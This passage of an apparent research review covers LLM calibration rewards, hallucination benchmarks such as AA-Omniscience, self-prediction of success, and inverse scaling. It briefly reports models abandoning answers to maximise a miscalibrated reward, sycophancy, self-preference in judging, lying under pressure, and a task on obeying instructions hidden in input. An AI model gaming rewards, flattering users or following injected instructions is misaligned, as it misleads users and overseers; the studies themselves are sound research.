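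The results are sensitive to the relative weight of the two terms. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model then earns more reward by giving up on every question it would probably get wrong. In the experiments, doubling the penalty cut accuracy on the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA from 21.0% to 9.6%, and on the easiest from 62.7% to 53.0%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on a set of harder mathematics problems but hardly changed on BigMath. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

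Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the combined reward differently. They considered users who each want an answer only if the model's confidence in it is above some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and withholding the answer earns $2t-1$, which is higher for users who are more averse to mistakes. The average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $2cz-c^2$, which equals $z-(c-z)^2$. Training on the Brier-type reward therefore in effect teaches a model to serve cautious and adventurous users equally well.

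### Results on trained and untrained tasks

On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 with the combined reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, though accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower with the combined reward. In a second experiment, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. ECE on mathematics was 0.39 before training, 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the combined one, while accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary reward and 72.7% with the combined one. The models trained with the combined reward were also instructed to reason about uncertainty, but most of the benefit came from the reward. Giving that instruction to the HotpotQA model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

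Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison independently and added a new method. Their models state separate confidences in the reasoning and the answer. The reward penalizes any gap between the two when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The table gives results for one of Damani's experiments and two of Lee and Lee's, which used mathematics problems for training. Results labelled "Untrained" are averages over other kinds of task.

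| Model and reward | Accuracy, trained (%) | ECE, trained | Accuracy, untrained (%) | ECE, untrained | AUROC, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5, 7 billion (HotpotQA)** | | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| **Qwen3, 8 billion (mathematics)** | | | | | |
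| Before training | 55.6 | 0.42 | 51.4 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Correctness only | 66.6 | 0.32 | 47.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Correctness and Brier | 66.0 | 0.16 | 51.0 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.15 | 51.6 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| **Llama, 8 billion (mathematics)** | | | | | |
| Before training | 33.2 | 0.63 | 46.0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Correctness only | 59.5 | 0.35 | 40.5 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Correctness and Brier | 52.1 | 0.29 | 42.1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
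| RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The gains partly carry over to untrained tasks. In all three cases, calibration on these tasks was better than before training with the Brier-type reward and worse with the ordinary reward. But the HotpotQA model's ECE was still seven times as high on other tasks as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to an unfamiliar question, so that its confidence levels added up to more than 100%.

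Some of the improvement also comes from lower confidence on all answers. When Lee and Lee trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics, the Brier-type reward gave an ECE of 0.20 on untrained tasks, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary reward. But its AUROC on those tasks was only 0.54, so the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. RL-ARC may encourage lower confidence because its extra penalties are smallest when both confidences are low. The reward is therefore highest when confidence is somewhat below the true chance of being right. The Llama model became better calibrated but lost 7 points of accuracy on mathematics under the plain Brier-type reward and 3 points under RL-ARC.

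In a more striking case of transfer, Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant on mathematics alone, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading 2025 models that answered far more of the questions correctly. A small model can therefore be as well calibrated as a much more capable one.

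A reward can improve calibration without following the Brier score. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for a confidence from 1 to 10. The model gets a bonus if it is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or less, and an equal penalty otherwise. In theory this is a cruder incentive, since 6 and 10 are rewarded the same. The paper also adds a reward for solving problems that the model always failed before this training, and a penalty for failing those it always solved. Averaged over three text benchmarks, one of them drawn from the training data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.337 before training, 0.300 with the ordinary reward, 0.163 with the Brier-type reward and 0.107 with the paper's reward. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the Brier-type reward gave a lower ECE than the paper's reward (0.112 against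 0.159) but also lower accuracy (46.7% against 50.1%). The team also trained the Llama model on the Brier penalty alone. On questions like those in training, this gave the lowest ECE of any method, 0.060, but cut accuracy from 37.2% to 13.1%.

### Changing only the reward

These experiments all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show how well the methods work on the leading systems. They are better evidence about cause, because researchers can train the same model in the same way and change only the reward. Tan and colleagues did this with a series of rewards under which honest confidence is always an optimal policy. The rewards differ in how heavily they punish claiming too much compared with claiming too little. The ordinary reward punishes neither and is at the overconfident end of the series. Across three small models, average confidence relative to accuracy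 broadly followed the order of the rewards. The exception was a Qwen3 model on one mathematics set, where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.

Calibration depends on what training rewards, so it can improve or worsen as capability rises. On HotpotQA, training with either of two rewards raised the same base model's accuracy from 40% to over 60%. One reward led the model to state near-certainty in every answer, while the other brought its stated confidence to within about 3 percentage points of its accuracy.

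## Do more capable models know when they do not know?

Most users never see a confidence score, so they depend on the model to flag questions it can't answer reliably. This requires the model both to distinguish its likely correct answers from its likely errors and to abstain when an answer is doubtful. More capable models answer more questions correctly, but they are not reliably better at recognising which ones they will get wrong.

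### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

The problem starts in the training of the base model, and good calibration does not prevent it. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. It is perfectly calibrated, yet any date it names has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by treating any base model as a classifier of true and false statements. The classifier counts a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. When there are far more wrong answers than right ones, a calibrated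 model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements. The classifier does badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A finished assistant need not behave this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but they argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while abstaining scores 0, so even an unlikely guess is better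 than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions may still favour a partly false answer over an admission of ignorance.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of answering is

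$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75% it can expect 0, the same as for abstaining. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain, although the same guess would earn 0.6 points on average under ordinary grading.

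Unless the question states a confidence threshold, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model suits every penalty for wrong answers. If the question does state one, the same model can do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right is above it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence score.

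Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how strongly developers respond to that reward. They did not regrade a benchmark and observe whether the next models abstained more. The experiments with calibrated rewards described earlier are better evidence that incentives matter, because changing the reward changed the same model's confidence. Search tools help with missing facts, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

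### Counting wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ standing for the number of replies of each kind,

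$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, not that half of its answers are false. The table shows two invented models and two real ones from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. The last three columns can be calculated from the first two, apart from rounding, if partly correct replies count as neither right nor wrong.

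| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Right, of right and wrong answers (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 50 | 50 | 25 | 67 | 25 |
| Invented model B | 25 | 30 | 22.5 | 53 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 44 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | 42 | −6 |

Model B has a far lower hallucination rate than model A, but it gives almost as many wrong answers and only half as many right ones, so an answer from model A is more likely to be right. Similarly, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch and GPT-5 had one of the highest, but their answers were about equally likely to be right. Haiku's advantage was giving fewer than half as many wrong answers overall as GPT-5.

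One weakness of the index is that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### Size, general ability and abstention

Larger models usually know more facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at launch that they scored higher on accuracy but not always on its Omniscience Index. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it hallucinated less. General ability did not reliably predict Omniscience Index scores either. In the same paper, MiniMax M2 and the larger GPT-OSS model did well on the company's overall intelligence index but badly on this one, while Llama 3.1 did the reverse.

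A model can also lead a reliability benchmark by knowing more, while still guessing at almost everything it doesn't know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the benchmark's index, against 4.8 for the previous leader, Claude 4.1 Opus. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points higher than Grok 4's. These figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on only a few.

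In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, dropping questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores on the two are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning effort, first on both accuracy (79%) and the index (67). The difference between these scores means it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. When it gives a right or wrong answer, it is right 87% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus on the easier test a year earlier. The newer model is therefore a much better source of facts, but its hallucination rate is higher. Of the questions it does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to about 57% (12/21), against 48% for Opus.

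That comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, because learning more facts can raise the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, even though it makes no new mistakes. The rate rises because wrong answers now make up a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right.

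This quirk also affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in its general intelligence index, and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore earns about 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, its score would fall to 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.00, even though it would give no more wrong answers.

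Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, so each can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's figure. The top three entries for accuracy are all Fable at different reasoning efforts. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it is a very small model, and such models know few facts. A low rate can come from good judgement or from declining nearly every question, and the rate alone does not show which.

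Google's results also suggest that abstention can change quickly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model on the old test. The questions have since changed, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 91% to 4%. How often a model abstains seems to depend heavily on its developer's choices, and a large gain in accuracy does not bring more abstention.

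### Predicting success on coding tasks

A model loses little by declining to answer a factual question, but when it works as an agent, taking many steps with tools to complete a task, misjudging its own ability can waste hours or damage something. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their own success.

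In one, they asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would not, an ability measured by AUROC. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with general capability. In the Claude family, each more capable model was less overconfident than the one before, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Claude models were partly catching up, since most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

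In another experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each a Python problem that would earn it a dollar if it succeeded and cost it a dollar if it failed. It could decline any offer, and it saw the results of its earlier attempts. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve about half. Accepting everything or nothing would therefore break even on average, while accepting only the problems it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as often as at the start and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not. Its predictions were already somewhat better than chance, so declining more offers removed more failures than successes. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet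 model.

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the others at predicting success, and sometimes worse. This experiment tests reasoning more fairly than the other two, in which the researchers switched reasoning off to stop models from solving the short problems before giving an estimate.

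In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three slightly newer models on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One agent wrote the solution. Other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success before it started, partway through and after it finished. These other agents could read the code but not run it.

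| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (%) | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Average prediction after the attempt (%) | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the attempt, told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after the attempt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after the attempt, told to find bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

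All three models were highly overconfident, and seeing the finished work did not help. If anything, their estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it, although with only 100 problems the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible solution raises the models' confidence. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the task depended on a detail it could not look up. The agent that saw the finished code judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

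Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell by similar amounts on the problems Claude went on to solve and those it did not. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the new prompt, but did not make the model any better at recognising its failures. The other two models' estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which suggests that their judgement improved, but the evidence is weak.

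The newest models in Barkan's study are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kaddour and colleagues did not compare different sizes of one model. Agents have since become far better at this kind of work, so measured overconfidence could shrink even if their self-knowledge has not changed. New tests would therefore need to report AUROC or use tasks that the latest models still often fail.

### Choosing when to ask for help

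In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had the model choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system before attempting it, rather than give a probability. To determine which choice was right, they had the model try each problem five times. They counted a mathematics problem as within its ability if any attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did, because correct guesses are more likely there.

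They scored the choices by macro F1, which averages how well the model identifies the problems it can solve and those it can't. A perfect score is 1, but a model that can solve 80% of the problems and always chooses to try scores only 0.44, because it never identifies one it can't solve. The table gives the mathematics results for four sizes of Qwen3, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the right choice.

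| Qwen3 size (billion parameters) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Without training, the largest model was no better at this than one an eighth of its size. Size made similarly little difference on science questions, and in the OLMo2 family the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower on mathematics than the 7-billion one (0.67 against 0.74). Small differences between sizes are hard to interpret, because larger models can solve more of the problems, which changes the mix of right choices. Training had a much bigger effect than those differences and did not reduce the models' ability to solve problems. A simpler method, training the model to imitate the correct labels, often ruined that ability. On average, it left about a third of the original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science.

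All these models are small and have downloadable weights, so the study cannot show how well the leading systems choose without such training. But it shows that even a 1.7-billion-parameter model can learn to choose fairly well, and that larger models do not automatically gain this skill.

### Predicting their own behaviour

A model that predicts its own failures may be using knowledge of itself, or only knowledge of which problems are hard for AI models in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separated these possibilities using nine sets of tests. Most measured behaviour rather than correctness, such as whether a model lies under pressure, misuses tools or abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers measured how often each model did these things in different situations, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between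 the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour was +0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to +0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave +0.35. Models' statements about themselves were therefore no better a guide to their behaviour than general statements about AI. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

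One of the nine tests did concern correctness. It asked models to predict which academic subjects they would do well in. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their results at +0.43, but the average results of other models were a much better predictor, at +0.83. Models mostly do poorly in the same subjects, so there was little specific to each model to predict. Some of the discrimination in the coding studies could likewise come from recognizing which problems are generally difficult.

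The study tested six small and medium-sized models and three stronger ones from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a small amount of reasoning. On the four tests suitable for comparing them, the stronger models' correlation was only 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. This interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement, and the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

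Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training changed how they acted, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. To account for the same problem, Yang and colleagues measured each model's problem-solving ability again after training and scored its choices against the new results.

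## On which tasks do more capable models do worse?

On some tasks, larger or newer models do worse than their predecessors, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Many of the early examples have since faded or reversed. But a few weaknesses have grown, and in 2026 researchers found a new one in forecasts of epidemics and prices.

### Misconceptions and traps

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A larger base model better predicts what people write, which can include their mistakes. Lin and colleagues therefore expected training that rewards something other than imitating web text to improve truthfulness more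 than size alone would.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find more such tasks. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes, and none met the criteria for the larger ones. To exclude quirks of particular models, the organisers also tested the entries on private models that contestants could not use. People agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples checked, so the tasks were not hard for humans. The organisers proposed four causes:

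| Proposed cause | Example from a winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | The prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to use the new value |
| The model imitates faulty patterns in its training text | The model has to conclude from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Someone has added "not" to an ordinary question, which changes the right answer |
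| Correct examples in the prompt are misleading | In the examples, good bets win and bad ones lose, but the final bet turns out the other way |

Trends on these tasks often reversed in larger models. With the added "not", for instance, a small model might guess and be right half the time, a larger one might answer the original question and be wrong nearly every time, and a still larger one might account for the "not". *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found such recoveries on several tasks, but performance on four others kept getting worse under the standard test. Even after a recovery, the largest model often did no better than the smallest. On one winning task, which tested whether models follow instructions hidden in their input, performance first improved with scale and then declined.

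*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families, using TruthfulQA scores for truthfulness and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, for reasoning. In many families, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among the small models, but both improved together above a certain size. Amin estimates that size at 3.5 billion parameters for the Pythia family, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, which falls within that interval, so the data do not rule out a trade-off across the whole family.

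The differences between model families are more informative than any single threshold. Amin's estimates of the threshold range from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which were trained on carefully selected data, showed no trade-off at any size tested. Among 34 leading models from ten developers, those with higher reasoning scores also tended to have higher truthfulness scores (a correlation of +0.72).

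### Fewer unanswered questions, more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The researchers gave the models tasks in addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They phrased each task in 15 ways and classed every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

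Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to phrasing. They also avoided far fewer questions, but they got many of the questions they no longer avoided wrong. As a result, post-trained models gave wrong answers to a larger share of all questions than base models did. This is an actual increase in errors, whereas the hallucination rate can rise simply because a model learns more facts. But some of the change reflects models learning to respond in the expected form, because the avoidant category included text that did not answer the question at all, which base models often produce.

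Zhou and colleagues also rated the difficulty of each question by the percentage of people they expected to fail it. The models made fewer mistakes on easy questions than on hard ones, but were rarely fully reliable even on the easiest. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions. The researchers found no range of difficulty where users could safely rely on the models, either because the models made no mistakes or because people could spot them.

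These results are for models from 2023 and earlier. The two Gemini 4 models above show that developers can now build capable models that guess much less.

### Forecasting growth that stops

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found inverse scaling in much newer models. It tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (114 on Epoch AI's capability index) to Claude Opus 4.6 (155). Each model forecast a future number by giving five percentiles. Its 90th percentile, for example, is the number it gives the outcome a 90% chance of staying below.

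The researchers first saw the pattern in a simulated strategy game, where models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population. More capable models were better at short-range forecasts but worse at long-range ones. To find out why, the team simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention made them decline. The team gave the models 60 steps of the rise as unlabelled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In a control experiment, the series rose in a straight line before a similar fall.

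The table gives the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality, which is +1 if more capable models always do better and −1 if they always do worse.

| Series | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, longest range | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line control | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
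| House prices, 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

More capable models did better than less capable ones when a fall followed straight-line growth, so the fall alone does not explain the failure. The failure occurred only when growth accelerated and then reversed. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the growth had ended, which makes the failure look more common than it would be in practice. The measles test is fairer in this respect because it used every state and season with adequate data from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 series. Influenza outbreaks grew less explosively, and the influenza test showed no inverse scaling.

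The failure was mostly in the upper tail, the high values forecast as possible but unlikely. In the strategy game, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest range to −0.57 at the longest, while the 10th percentile's changed little. More capable models detected the growth and raised their upper estimates, but did not reduce their lower estimates to allow for a collapse. The high estimates helped when growth continued but were far too high when it stopped.

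Sometimes the whole forecast followed the trend. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazil's late-1980s prices, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its median forecasts were still about seven million times the actual outcome.

The team also tested Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, to separate the effects of size and post-training. Both greater size and post-training made forecasts worse on epidemic series that ended in a decline. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of these series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

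Missing context explains only part of the failure. Someone who sees only a list of rapidly rising numbers may have good reason to expect the rise to continue, and adding context did help in some cases. When the researchers added that the measles numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks moved from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date reversed the COVID-19 result, from −0.49 to +0.39, though stronger models may have recalled how the pandemic unfolded. For hyperinflation, context made no difference, even though models correctly identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly.

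### Why a yes-or-no score reverses the result

The strategy game also included yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60, and more capable models did better on these (+0.45). They also did better (+0.50) when Merrill and colleagues converted the models' percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts for the four game quantities that often decline, so the format of the questions did not cause the result.

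The reversal comes from the scoring rule. The Brier score described earlier uses one threshold, such as today's level. For numerical forecasts, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier penalties at every possible threshold:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

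Suppose a town has 100 cases this week and two models forecast the number ten weeks from now. The weaker model gives a 40% chance of 50 cases and a 60% chance of 300. The stronger one gives a 20% chance of 50, a 40% chance of 300 and a 40% chance of 2,000. The actual number turns out to be 200.

Asked whether there will be more than 100 cases, the weaker model would say 60% and the stronger one 80%. The answer is yes, so their Brier scores are (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The stronger model wins. CRPS repeats this calculation at every other threshold:

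| Thresholds | More cases than this? | Weaker model's penalty | Stronger model's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 200 | Yes | 0.4² × 150 = 24 | 0.2² × 150 = 6 |
| 200 to 300 | No | 0.6² × 100 = 36 | 0.8² × 100 = 64 |
| 300 to 2,000 | No | 0 | 0.4² × 1,700 = 272 |
| CRPS | | 60 | 342 |

The stronger model now does nearly six times worse, almost entirely because it assigned a 40% chance to 2,000 cases. A yes-or-no question about 100 cases cannot detect that mistake.

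Which score matters depends on the decision. A health department that only needs to know whether cases will rise would do better with the stronger model, while a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare would do better with the weaker one. CRPS also penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate that is off by the same factor. If the outcome is 200 cases, a forecast of 2,000 misses by 1,800, but a forecast of 20 misses by only 180. This asymmetry makes the effect larger when growth is exponential.

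### How long published weaknesses last

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They kept the setup the same for every model and fitted a trend to show how each effect changed with release date. They counted a finding as expired if the effect's estimated size in September 2026 was no more than a fifth of its size in the original paper.

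By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. One expired finding came from a 2023 study in which 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references when given the same prompts. Other expired findings include errors in counting letters and a tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objects.

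Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, written for the Russian site TechInsider, that such effects lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic after six weeks, while a stereotype of Black women as "strong" lasted more than three years.

Widely cited weaknesses may fade faster than obscure ones, because developers know about them and can train against them. Many studies are also out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications of comparative studies and found that the median model was 15.6 months old at publication. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 article which reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some types of exam question. The only model tested was GPT-4o,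 which dates from 2024.

### Which weaknesses persist

Most of the findings that no longer hold concern tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic or finding a fact in a long document. Developers can measure failures on these tasks and reward models for avoiding them. The weaknesses that persist or grow mostly concern preferences and judgement. Three grew: models favour their own writing when judging, match their praise to the user's stated preference, and choose unevenly when asked for random numbers. No single answer is right when the task is to pick a random number, and rewarding models for settling on the best answer may discourage the variety the task requires.

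This division has exceptions. Some failures with clear answers have lessened but not disappeared, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learnt that A is B cannot work out that B is A. Some judgement problems, such as a preference for longer answers, have also lessened.

*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) supports the result on self-preference. It reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

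Agreement with users (sycophancy) has at least two causes, which may explain why one form faded while another grew. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that give in because they lack the knowledge to answer from models that give in despite having it. Lack of knowledge explained most of the failures of a small Llama model, but not those of a similar-sized Qwen model. More knowledge should reduce the failures caused by lacking it, but not necessarily the others.

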